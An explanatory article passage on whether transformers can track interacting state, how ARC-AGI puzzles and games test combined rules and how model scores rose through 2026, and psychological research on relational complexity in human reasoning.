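Being in TC0 also has limited practical advantage. In Liu, Ash and colleagues' construction for solvable automata, the number of layers doesn't depend on input length, but it grows faster than the square of the number of states. A machine with 80 states could need thousands of layers, while combining neighbours takes only seven rounds for 100 inputs. The fixed-depth method may be better only for inputs far longer than any test would use.

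The way a task is written can affect its difficulty. Merrill and colleagues show that tracking a chess position is as hard as tracking five objects as they are shuffled, if each move is written only as the squares a piece leaves and enters. Their proof uses a sequence of twelve moves that swaps two pieces. Standard chess notation also includes the type of piece, which reveals part of the position and may make tracking easier.

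### What trained transformers learn

To test whether training finds these shortcuts, Liu, Ash and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, including shuffles of five objects. Each sequence had 100 inputs, and the networks had to give the state after each input. On every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. With at most 16 layers for 100 inputs, these networks can't have used one layer per step. They also can't have memorised the answers, because they saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible.

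The shortcuts worked less well on sequences unlike those in training. One automaton was a light switch, where each input either flips the switch or does nothing. The networks trained on sequences in which about half the inputs were flips, and their accuracy fell when that proportion changed. They seem to have counted the flips and checked whether the total was odd, which fails for totals that were rare in training. They also did much worse on sequences longer than those they had trained on. A recurrent network, which updates its state after each input and needs no total, had perfect accuracy in both tests.

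Merrill and colleagues compared three tasks that each have 60 states and 60 possible moves, so that only the way the moves combine differs:

| Task | Does order matter? | Class | Layers a transformer needed for longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding modulo 60 | No | TC0 | No steady increase |
| Even shuffles of four objects, beside a counter modulo 5 | Yes | TC0 | More |
| Even shuffles of five objects | Yes | Hardest in NC1 | More |

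An even shuffle consists of an even number of swaps. For each sequence length, the experimenters recorded the fewest layers needed to reach 90% accuracy. In theory, a fixed number of layers should be enough for the four-object task, but transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more as the sequences grew. Whether they needed more layers depended on whether order mattered, rather than on whether the task was in TC0. Merrill and colleagues suggest that these networks may be unable to express some solutions in TC0, or that training may fail to find them. A recurrent network needed only one layer for all three tasks.

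Merrill and Sabharwal measured how far extra layers go. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of even five-object shuffles and recorded the longest stretch n that each size could handle with at least 95% accuracy. The results fit

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

This corresponds to about 23 shuffles for 6 layers, 55 for 12 and 310 for 24. Doubling the number of shuffles takes about five more layers, close to the four in the theoretical formula. Making the network wider helped far less. With 6 layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven shuffles. The fits use the best run at each size, and the width fit has only four points.

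Training doesn't always find the short solution. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) reports accurate solutions for more than half of the automata it tested on sequences of 64 inputs, but the number of layers needed did not always match the predicted six.

### Looking inside the models

A correct answer doesn't show which method a model used. Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models, mostly a 160-million-parameter model, on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. To trace the method, they changed the first shuffle, which changed the final arrangement. They then copied internal values from the original run into one layer of the new run, but only for the first part of the sequence, and checked whether the original answer came back.

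If a model works through the shuffles one at a time, information should advance by one position per layer, whereas if it combines neighbouring shuffles, the distance should double with each layer. The experimenters found the doubling pattern. They found no evidence of step-by-step tracking or of a method that finishes in a fixed number of layers, although the counting method for three objects would make the latter possible.

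Some models also used a rule of thumb based on whether each shuffle contains an even or odd number of swaps. Adding these up shows whether the final arrangement is even or odd, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible arrangements of five objects. Models that used the rule generally did worse on longer sequences, where they began to get the arrangement wrong while still correctly identifying it as even or odd.

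The method a model learned depended partly on chance, since reordering the same training data could change it. Training a model first to predict only even or odd pushed it towards the rule of thumb.

So a model that correctly reports the hundredth arrangement may not have worked it out from the ninety-ninth. The evidence is good but indirect, because other methods could also produce it. Li, Guo and Andreas also leave open whether models handle stories in ordinary language this way.

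### Running the same layers again

A designer can have a model run the same layers several times instead of adding more. Lee and colleagues did this with a small network that combined attention with a fixed-size memory. It read four unrelated rows of 24 cells, one at a time, and lost access to each row before reading the next. It then had to give, in a single pass, the value that the first cell of each row would have after t steps of Rule 110. Increasing t makes the calculation longer without changing how much the network must remember.

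Accuracy fell quickly as t increased. At 32 steps, the ordinary network reached about 10% after nearly five billion tokens of training, close to the 6% expected from guessing each of the four cells by coin toss. Running the layers twice over each row before clearing it raised accuracy to about 20%, and three or four runs raised it above 30%. The network had the same memory throughout, so memory can't explain the improvement. Even the best version was usually wrong, and Lee and colleagues say their results concern learning within a fixed training budget, not what the design could ever learn.

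Their second task, Depo, is a multi-hop lookup. The network reads a shuffled list of links that form a circle of up to 75 points. It must then output the point k links after a given one. Each link leads to the point where the next one starts, but nothing changes during the lookup.

| Runs over the text | Longest lookup with clear progress |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 links |
| 2 | 4 links |
| 4 | 16 links (just beginning) |

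The tests covered only 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 links. The numbers look like doubling, which a network could achieve by joining pairs of links into longer links, then joining those, as it can with shuffles. But three cases are too few to establish this, and more training might have changed all of them.

The gains were smaller on arithmetic problems written in ordinary language. A two-billion-parameter model had to answer these without writing out any reasoning. Running its middle layers six times raised its accuracy from 74.2% to 81.2% on problems with six operations and from 35.1% to 38.8% on problems with eight. On problems with two or four operations, it often did nearly as well without the extra runs.

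Chen (2026), in *THINKING DEEPER, NOT LONGER*, found a more regular pattern with a repeated block of fewer than a million parameters. Accuracy rose once the number of repetitions matched the depth of the task. The rise was abrupt for deciding whether one point in a network can reach another, but gradual for nested logical formulas and for relationships described in text.

The abrupt rise is partly a result of the design. In the network task, Chen allowed each point to exchange information only with its direct neighbours, so information could travel just one link per repetition. A model under that restriction can't answer a question about eight links in four repetitions, whatever it has learned. The other two tasks had no such restriction, so they are better evidence about how repetition helps when a model can find shortcuts.

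Chen's model also handled longer paths than those in training, while ordinary transformers with a fixed number of layers hardly did. But the experimenter had to choose the number of repetitions. A related model that determines when to stop hardly increased its repetitions for harder problems, and its accuracy fell to chance at eight links.

### Writing the steps out

A model that writes out its reasoning can carry out more steps in sequence without any change to its layers. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass, so the first layer can use a result that took all the layers to compute. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. A number of tokens proportional to n is enough to track n shuffles of five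 objects.

A transformer that writes only about log n tokens of reasoning can still solve only problems in TC0, because so few tokens allow only polynomially many different texts, and a circuit of fixed depth can check all of them at the same time.

In experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues, transformers without written steps mostly scored about 20% on shuffles of five objects, the same as guessing one of five numbers. Transformers trained to write the partial results solved the task even with few layers. To check that the extra information in training was not the cause, the researchers gave other transformers the same partial results as training targets but did not let them read the results back. These transformers could not solve the task well. For addition modulo 7, training with these targets alone was enough at moderate lengths even with few layers, as expected for a task in TC0.

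Written steps also greatly helped models compute the output of a circuit of logic gates, a problem that is P-complete, like Rule 110. The experimenters measured whether a model predicted every step correctly when given the correct preceding steps. This is stricter than checking only the final answer, but it doesn't show how well a model recovers from its own mistakes.

Written reasoning makes deep tasks possible for a fixed network, but it gives up most of the time saved by doing steps side by side. In the tree-shaped questions of Yehudai and colleagues, the number of steps in a row with written reasoning depends on the size of the whole tree, not just on its number of levels.

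### Models that reason at length or run code

The trained models in these experiments ranged from under a million to about two billion parameters, and most had to answer without writing anything first. Their failures are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do when they reason at length. Such a model can write down the arrangement after every shuffle, so neither the TC0 limit nor the number of layers prevents it from finishing.

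There is little direct evidence on large models, and it is old. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which the leading models of the time were almost perfect at finding connections in small networks. It also cites work showing that transformers have more trouble learning the task as networks get bigger.

The product baseline still applies to a model that writes out its steps. With 99.9% accuracy per shuffle and no corrections, it would track a thousand shuffles correctly in about 37% of attempts. A low score could therefore mean that the model is slightly unreliable at each step, even if it has no difficulty with how the steps interact. The results for small models apply better to large models that answer without writing out steps, though whether those models would use the same shortcuts is unknown.

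If the model can run code, the number of steps hardly matters. A few lines of Python can carry out any of the four tasks, and they will run Rule 110 as accurately for 32,000 steps as for 32. A correct answer then shows that the model turned the stated rules into a program, which it can do by writing each rule separately. But when nobody states the rules, as in games with persistent state, the model has to work out how the state changes before it can write the program.

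## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games: several rules in one task

Unlike the state-tracking tasks, which give the solver the rules, the ARC-AGI benchmarks require the solver to infer the rules from examples before applying them. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded with Mike Knoop, has since released two successors and holds yearly competitions.

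Each task in the first two versions usually gives the solver two to five pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows an input and the output that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver must then draw the whole output for a new input. A grid has at most 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. Each task has its own rule, and the rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

Many of the early rules were a single transformation, such as "objects fall down", so programs could solve them by trying one transformation after another until something fit the examples. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2020 competition the best entry solved 20% of the hidden tasks and all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by this kind of search.

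Combining rules makes such a search longer, especially when the program can't check the rules separately. Suppose it has a library of 100 transformations and a task uses three. If each transformation affects its own part of the grid, the program can try 100 candidates on each part, or 300 in all. If the examples show only the joint effect of all three, it may have to try 100³ (one million) sequences.

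### What depends on what in ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but was designed to make search less useful. Chollet and colleagues wanted tasks with several simultaneous rules, "often interacting with each other". They also wanted rules that apply repeatedly, rules that depend on a cue in the grid, and symbols whose meaning the task defines. They give an example of each.

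Task 898e7135 is their example of simultaneous rules. The solver crops the grid to a framed rectangle, rescales the coloured objects, and puts each one into the hole of the same shape inside the frame. The steps depend on each other as follows:

1. Finding the frame requires no other result.
2. Cropping the grid requires the frame.
3. Matching an object to a hole also requires the frame, because the holes are inside it.
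4. Rescaling the object requires the match, because the hole sets the size.
5. Placing the object requires the crop, the match and the rescaled object.

The longest path has four steps: finding the frame, matching an object to its hole, rescaling the object and placing it. Extra objects would add work but no depth, as long as each hole has its own shape, because placing one object doesn't change where another belongs. If an object has one colour and exactly fills its hole, the solver may be able to skip the rescaling and paint the hole in that colour. By the definitions used here, applying these rules is a short chain repeated side by side for each object, so the task is not an interacting one.

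Task cbebaa4b is deeper because the solver places objects one after another, and the position and orientation of each depend on where the previous ones went. Placing eight objects this way gives a path of eight steps. Chollet and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to predict where an object goes without first placing all the earlier ones. That claim may be too strong. If the fit between two neighbours depends only on their shapes, a solver can join the third object to the fourth before knowing where either will end up, just as it can combine neighbouring shuffles. Eight objects would then take three rounds of joining. This shortcut fails if a placement also depends on which cells are still free.

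This task has one rule applied many times, and later objects don't move earlier ones, so it is a chained task. It requires more consecutive steps than 898e7135 but fewer kinds of step.

The other two examples are shallower. In task e3721c99, coloured rectangles with holes form a key, and each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. Once the solver has read the key, it can colour each shape without looking at the others. In task b5ca7ac4, the solver stacks each shape on one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of the shape's outline determines which side. The solver can choose each shape's side independently, though the shape's place in the stack may depend on what is already there.

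None of the four tasks has rules that keep changing each other's values, as the position, counter and lamp did in the opening section, but four is a small sample, and the rules in other tasks may interact more. Even in these four, finding one rule can depend on finding another. In 898e7135, it is hard to test a guess about how much to enlarge an object without also guessing which hole it fills, because the example outputs show only the finished picture.

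### Why scores fell

The first results were very low. These are scores on hidden tasks in May 2025:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| ARChitects (2024 competition winner) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| o3-mini (high) | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Icecuber (2020 competition winner) | 17.0% | 1.6% |

Chollet and colleagues don't treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as meaningful, so the last column can't be used to rank the systems. In a set of 120 tasks, a score of 3.0% is about four tasks.

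Besides rules that interact, ARC-AGI-2 also has larger grids, more objects in each grid, more concepts in each task, and less resemblance to anything published before. Its designers also tried to exclude tasks that a simple search could solve. They had no matched pairs of tasks that kept the rules and grids the same and changed only whether the rules interact, so o3's results don't establish that it could handle single rules but not interacting ones.

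Some of these changes could lower scores a lot even if the rules didn't interact. Suppose each rule in a task were as hard as a whole ARC-AGI-1 task, so that o3 found it 53% of the time. The product baseline would then be 15% for three rules, 4% for five and 2% for six. Most ARC-AGI-2 tasks probably don't have as many as five rules that hard, so the number of rules is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Grid size could explain some of the rest. A model that writes out a grid cell by cell and gets each cell right 99.9% of the time produces a perfect 10 × 10 grid in 90% of attempts, but a perfect 30 × 30 grid in only 41%.

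### How people did on the same puzzles

The foundation tested the candidate tasks on 407 people, who worked alone at computers in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at test grids and got 8,277 right, or 62%.

That figure includes many tasks that the foundation later dropped. It kept a task only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids. On the retained tasks, people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when Chollet and colleagues aggregated the results by task. Occupation, programming experience and mathematical background didn't clearly predict how well someone did.

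Removing the tasks that people failed, while keeping those that models failed, favours people. But it raised the human success rate on test grids only from 62% to 66%, so it can't explain why people did so much better than o3. Whatever changed between the two versions lowered the scores of early 2025 models far more than it lowered human scores.

Chollet and colleagues didn't test which feature of the tasks made them hard for people. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) come closer to doing so in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*. They gave 75 tasks from the ARC-AGI-1 training set (CogARC) to 40 people under supervision and 220 people online. Participants had three tries at each task and solved an average of 89.5% of tasks in the supervised group and 80.1% online.

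Three raters had scored the complexity of each task from 1 to 3. The researchers measured difficulty by how many tries people needed, counting a complete failure as four. In the online group, these features correlated with difficulty as follows:

| Feature of the task | Correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|
| Rated complexity of the rule | 0.61 |
| Cells that the solver had to change | 0.12 |
| Size of the test grid | 0.05 |
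| Number of colours | −0.05 |

Only the correlation with complexity was statistically significant, and the complexity ratings account for about 37% of the variation in difficulty between tasks. Grid size seems to have little effect on difficulty for people, at least up to the 21 × 21 grids in CogARC. This makes it a poor explanation for human difficulty on ARC-AGI-2, but we can't infer the same for models, which usually receive a grid as text.

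The ratings can't show whether interaction makes a rule harder, because the raters considered both the number of concepts in a rule and how its elements interact. One of their examples of a more complex rule turns every connected group of fewer than three same-coloured tiles green and leaves the rest alone. A solver can count and recolour each group without looking at the others, so by the definitions used here the rule is a two-step chain repeated side by side, even though it contains a condition. To test the effect of interaction, an experiment would have to vary the interaction while keeping the number of concepts fixed, as some laboratory studies of human reasoning do.

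CogARC shows that people's difficulty was mostly in finding the rule. On harder tasks, they looked longer before first changing the grid (r = 0.69), but they made no more unnecessary changes once they started drawing (r = −0.01). They also tended to make the same mistakes. On one pattern-completion task, 54 people submitted the correct grid on their first try, but more submitted one of three wrong grids. The people who submitted those wrong grids seem to have found a rule that looked plausible from the examples and applied it without much trouble.

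### From 3% to 91%

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the top score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks was 24%, at $0.20 per task, by the end of the 2025 competition in November. A year later the benchmark was close to solved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. Competition systems have to run offline on limited hardware, so the teams could not use the largest commercial models.

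*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which uses an open model with 176 billion parameters. Several copies of the model independently write and test programs that transform the grids, and another stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard.

The 91.25% score is well above the 66% or 75% that people averaged, but below the 100% that the foundation gives for people as a group. The 100% means that at least two people solved each task, out of the two to ten who attempted it, so no individual had to solve them all. Pooling results raises scores for machines too, as it did for the 2020 competition entries.

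The same uncertainty affected ARC-AGI-1. In late 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 88%, which Chollet and colleagues describe as above the nominal human baseline. Yet the first two people to try the hidden tasks had scored 97% and 98%. A larger study, H-ARC, which Ahn and colleagues cite, found that people averaged 76.2% on the public training tasks after three tries. Anyone who claims that a model has passed the human level on these benchmarks therefore needs to specify which people, which tasks and how many tries.

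It is also unclear how much of the rise reflects a better ability to combine rules in new ways. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could ask a model to invent similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, until the training data cover most of the kinds of task in the hidden set. The foundation believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not. As evidence, it points to Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to the colours in a puzzle as "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the benchmark's colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark.

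A model that has practised on millions of such tasks may have already seen the combination of rules in a hidden task, though the task is as deep as before. The 2026 scores are good evidence that AI systems can now find and apply composite rules of this kind, but weaker evidence that they could do so with rules unlike any in their training.

### Games with several mechanics

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

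The games' design rules address composition more directly than those of ARC-AGI-2. Difficulty should come from combining what the player learned on earlier levels, not from obscurity or growing complexity. Each game must have several mechanics, meaning rules about what actions and objects do. The foundation calls a game an "anti-pattern" if it has a single mechanic that only gets bigger or harder.

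This excludes games that grow only in size, but having several mechanics doesn't guarantee that they interact. A game could use one mechanic to open a door in one corner and another to sort blocks in a different corner, with neither affecting the other. Some of the published games clearly have interacting mechanics. In cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, so the earlier rotations determine which side receives the paint. In ar25, objects move as mirror images of each other, and on the second level the player can also move the axis of reflection, which changes where the mirrored object goes.

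The foundation also requires every game to differ from the rest. Its practical test compares the combined length of the shortest programs that solve game A and game B separately with the length of one program that solves both. If the joint program is at least 50% shorter, the two games are probably too similar. For example, if the separate programs have 200 lines each, or 400 in total, the pair would fail if the joint program had 200 lines or fewer. For two games with nothing in common, the joint program would need almost 400 lines.

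The same idea would measure overlap instead of interaction if applied to the rules inside a single game. A rule that moves red blocks left and one that moves blue blocks left can share a lot of code without ever affecting each other. Rules that interact strongly can also have almost no code in common. Program length doesn't measure interaction either, since the juxtaposed and interacting machines in the opening section need programs of almost the same length.

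### Who counts as the human baseline

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level. If the model takes 100, it gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and an unfinished level counts as zero.

The foundation changed the human baseline in this ratio from the second-best person on each level to roughly the median among those who finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to achieve. The new baseline and a higher cap on the score for a single level together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

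The baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, so a score of 100% means matching the people who succeeded. At least two people completed each game, which is why the foundation calls all of them solvable by humans. But across the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, people completed only 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, while only two of twelve finished sp80.

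### Noticing effects without working out the game

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the hidden games with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (0.40%), GPT-5.4 (0.20%) and Grok 4.20 (0.10%). These scores mean that the models rarely got beyond the opening levels, or did so very inefficiently. Because of the squared ratio and the weights, a model can finish more than 1% of levels and still score below 1%. In a game with five levels, for example, a model that beat only the first level, using five times as many actions as a human, would score 0.27%.

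For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 recorded runs by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out how that effect fitted into the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth action that one key rotated the container and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined the two into a plan to turn the container and then dip it.

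This resembles a compositionality gap, since the model knew both parts but failed the whole task. It is weaker evidence than a test that scores each part separately, because a player in cd82 also has to realise that the aim is to reproduce a target pattern. A model could know how rotation and paint interact and still fail because it didn't know the aim. AI coding tools also did much of the analysis by comparing the runs with written strategies, though people checked the findings.

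Winning a level didn't prove that a model had identified the rules either. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions, though its working theory was that a click teleported its character. That theory was wrong, but nothing in the first level depended on the difference between it and the actual rule. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, and the theory didn't help.

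### Keeping notes or keeping the reasoning

Much of the later improvement came from changing what a model could keep between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a game, carries forward only the notes the model writes. Under these conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on the hidden games in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and use compaction, which condenses a long conversation to fit the model's context window. With those settings, the same model solved all six levels of cd82, where no leading model had got past the first.

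The effect was even clearer with GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its headline scores as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

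| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The model and the games were the same in both columns. With preserved reasoning, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, so it could handle the way the mechanics combine. At maximum effort, it cost $17,332 to run with preserved reasoning and $26,098 without it, so extra computing doesn't explain the gain. With preserved reasoning at that setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

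The game shows its current grid at every turn, so a player that forgets earlier moves can still see most of the game's state. But it loses everything it learned from those moves, including what the keys do, which theories it has ruled out, what it was planning, and any values the game doesn't display. If it didn't write these down, it has to work them out again, which takes actions and lowers the score. People remember earlier moves, so in this respect the provider adapter is closer to the conditions under which people played.

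The comparison doesn't show which change mattered more, because the adapter both preserved the reasoning and managed the longer conversation. The row for no reasoning effort suggests that preserving hidden reasoning isn't the whole explanation. If that setting leaves little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, most of the 61.5-point gain must come from something else, such as a fuller record of the game.

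It also doesn't show that interacting mechanics make memory more important, because a player who forgets what the keys do will struggle even in a game whose mechanics never affect each other. To test this, researchers would have to run both kinds of game with both harnesses and check whether scores drop more on the interacting games when the model has only its notes. Without that comparison, the gap between the columns measures how much Astra depends on retained information, but the share due to interaction is unknown.

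Well-organised notes can make up for a good deal of lost reasoning. Astra's notes used a compact shorthand for positions, lengths and planned moves. The agents in Frieder's competition system save confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts in files that stay available after the conversation grows too long to keep. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, again using an open model without internet access.

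Other systems have the model write the game's rules as a program. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, the model drafts this program from its guess at the rules, checks it against everything that has happened so far, and then plans its moves inside the program. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 98.98% on the public games, with the newer Fable 5 replaying the games on which Opus did poorly.

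Astra did something similar when it could run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one file for finding a path, another for combat and a third for the patrols, then a script that compared its predictions with what happened. As in the state-tracking tasks, the program, not the model, works out the rules' joint effect, so a good score shows only that the model found the rules and how they connect.

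Scores on the public games are also a weaker guide to performance on new games, because anyone designing a harness can study the public ones. In the foundation's tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The researchers had developed the harness using three other public games. The foundation therefore bases its official scores on hidden games.

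Faisal reports that by December 2026 the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result with the standard harness, 81.2%. The gap between harnesses is therefore not limited to OpenAI's models, and it remains large even for models that can play almost perfectly when they keep their reasoning.

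Tufa Labs won the offline competition on ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 72.56%, and the competition's $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas, which would take the series beyond finding and combining the rules of a puzzle.

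## Human reasoners: counting rules and counting interactions

The complexity ratings of the ARC puzzles couldn't separate the number of concepts in a rule from the way they interact. Psychologists have come closer in other tasks by keeping the amount of material the same and changing how much of it a person has to consider at once.

### Reading bars together

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested people on statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. One of their topics was a preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones. With invented ratings, a two-way interaction might look like this:

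| | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate cake | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Carrot cake | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The preference for fresh cake grows by three points from chocolate to carrot, which readers can see only by comparing the rows. With a third variable, such as icing, the increase might be three points for iced cakes but one point for plain cakes. Each extra variable with two values doubles the number of bars in the graph, from 4 for a two-way interaction to 8, 16 and 32.

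The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading such data. They saw a bar graph of fictitious results with an incomplete description, and had to choose the wording that matched the graph.

The experiment had a control that most of the machine tests lack. It compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, which also take 8 bars, and one four-way interaction with a pair of three-way interactions. The experimenters kept the amount of text as equal as they could. Each pair is a juxtaposed task because a reader can finish one graph before looking at the other.

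Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and performance on five-way interactions was no better than chance. Confidence also fell, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), which quotes a participant on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." Since the main comparisons kept the number of bars constant, the amount to read probably doesn't explain the drop at four variables. It may explain some of the failure at five, because 32 bars are a lot to read.

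In the university's statement, Graeme Halford, who led the study, concludes that four dimensions are the most that humans can conceive of. This claim goes further than the experiment supports. A person with a pencil can subtract the bars in pairs, then subtract the differences in pairs, and so on. A four-way interaction takes 15 subtractions in four rounds and a five-way interaction takes 31 in five rounds, but each subtraction involves only two numbers. The experiment is better evidence about how much people can take in from a graph than about how complex an interaction they can work out.

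### What relational complexity counts

The theory behind the experiment comes from Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), who measure a task by its hardest step in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*. A task's relational complexity is the number of interacting variables a person has to consider at once in that step, using the easiest strategy available to people. If someone chooses a restaurant by how much money they have, the choice relates two variables, money and restaurant. If money matters less on important occasions, the choice relates three, and if hunger changes the balance again, it relates four. Halford and colleagues put the human limit at about four, though they expect it to vary somewhat.

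Counting the peas in a box takes many steps but has low relational complexity, because the person never has to relate more than a few things at once. Relational complexity therefore differs from both work and depth. It corresponds roughly to the largest number of arrows that meet at any one step in a dependency graph.

The interacting machine in the opening section requires 21 steps in sequence over seven turns, but each step relates only three values. When the counter is added to the position, for instance, the three values are the old position, the counter and the new position. A person with a pencil should find this tedious but not confusing. A four-way interaction read at a glance, by contrast, is a single step with many inputs. People can therefore find interacting rules hard because there are many steps in sequence or because one step involves too many values, and a test may have either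 difficulty without the other.

The limit of four variables depends on whether the outcome counts as a variable. In 1998, Halford and colleagues counted it, so a three-way interaction had four variables. They had asked 30 staff and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. The 2005 paper treats a four-way interaction as having four variables, although by the earlier count it has five.

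Halford and colleagues also give a way to check whether a relation really needs all its variables at once. Their example starts with three facts:

- John played tennis at the school.
- John played soccer at the park.
- Mark played soccer at the park.

One can split these three facts, which seem to relate three variables (person, game and place), into a list of who played what and a list of where each game took place. Joining the lists gives back exactly the same facts, so a reasoner never needs more than two variables at a time.

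This no longer works if we add the fact that Mark also played soccer at the school. The first list still has John playing soccer, and the second now has soccer at the school, so joining them produces a fourth soccer fact that nobody stated, that John played soccer at the school. Splitting the facts by person or by place also produces false ones. The material is only one line longer, but the game no longer determines the place, so the solver has to consider person, game and place together.

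This should be demanding because of the number of possible combinations. If four variables have ten possible values each, a single relation among all four has 10,000 possible combinations, while two separate relations between pairs have 200 in total.

### Making a problem smaller

People routinely handle problems with more than four variables, and Halford and colleagues describe two ways they do it. In segmentation, a person breaks the task into steps and does them one at a time, as in adding long numbers column by column. In chunking, a person treats several elements as one. For example, speed relates distance and time, but a driver can read it as a single position on a dial. But the dial doesn't show how the speed would change with a longer distance or a shorter time, so working that out requires going back to all three quantities.

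A person who can do neither may fall back on a simpler version of the problem that leaves out the most complex interaction. Halford and colleagues expect such a person to get most things right. A high score on a test of interacting rules is therefore weak evidence that the solver considered the interaction if most of the questions have the same answer either way.

But a person may have to understand how the parts of a problem are related before segmenting it. Halford and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle from John Sweller, an educational psychologist. If Friday comes five days after the day before yesterday, what day is tomorrow? Going back two days and forward five is the same as going forward three, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Each step is easy, but planning the steps is hard because "yesterday", "before", "after" and "Friday" all seem to need attention at once.

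The structure of a sentence can cause the same trouble. "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" contains three simple facts: the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. These are easy to understand as separate sentences, but in the original a reader has to match three people to three verbs almost at once.

### The same facts in a different order

If relational complexity matters, people should find one version of a task harder than another even when both contain the same facts. Halford and colleagues describe an experiment in which young children received statements about colored blocks, such as "red above green" and "green above blue". Some children built a tower from the blocks, and others had to predict whether red or blue would be higher. Building was easier, but children could build by following one statement at a time, whereas predicting required them to join two.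 When the experimenters controlled for the number of relations in each decision, they found no significant difference between building and predicting.

A commentary by James Waltz, Barbara Knowlton and Keith Holyoak, printed with Halford and colleagues' article, describes a similar comparison in adults. Participants read two to four statements about who was taller than whom and arranged name cards in order of height. In one version, the statements followed that order (Bob is taller than Fred, Fred is taller than Sam), so participants could extend the row one name at a time. The other version had the same number of statements and names, but the statements were scrambled.

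| | In order | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | above 80% | above 80% |
| Patients with damage to the temporal lobe | above 80% | above 80% |
| Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex | above 80% | chance |

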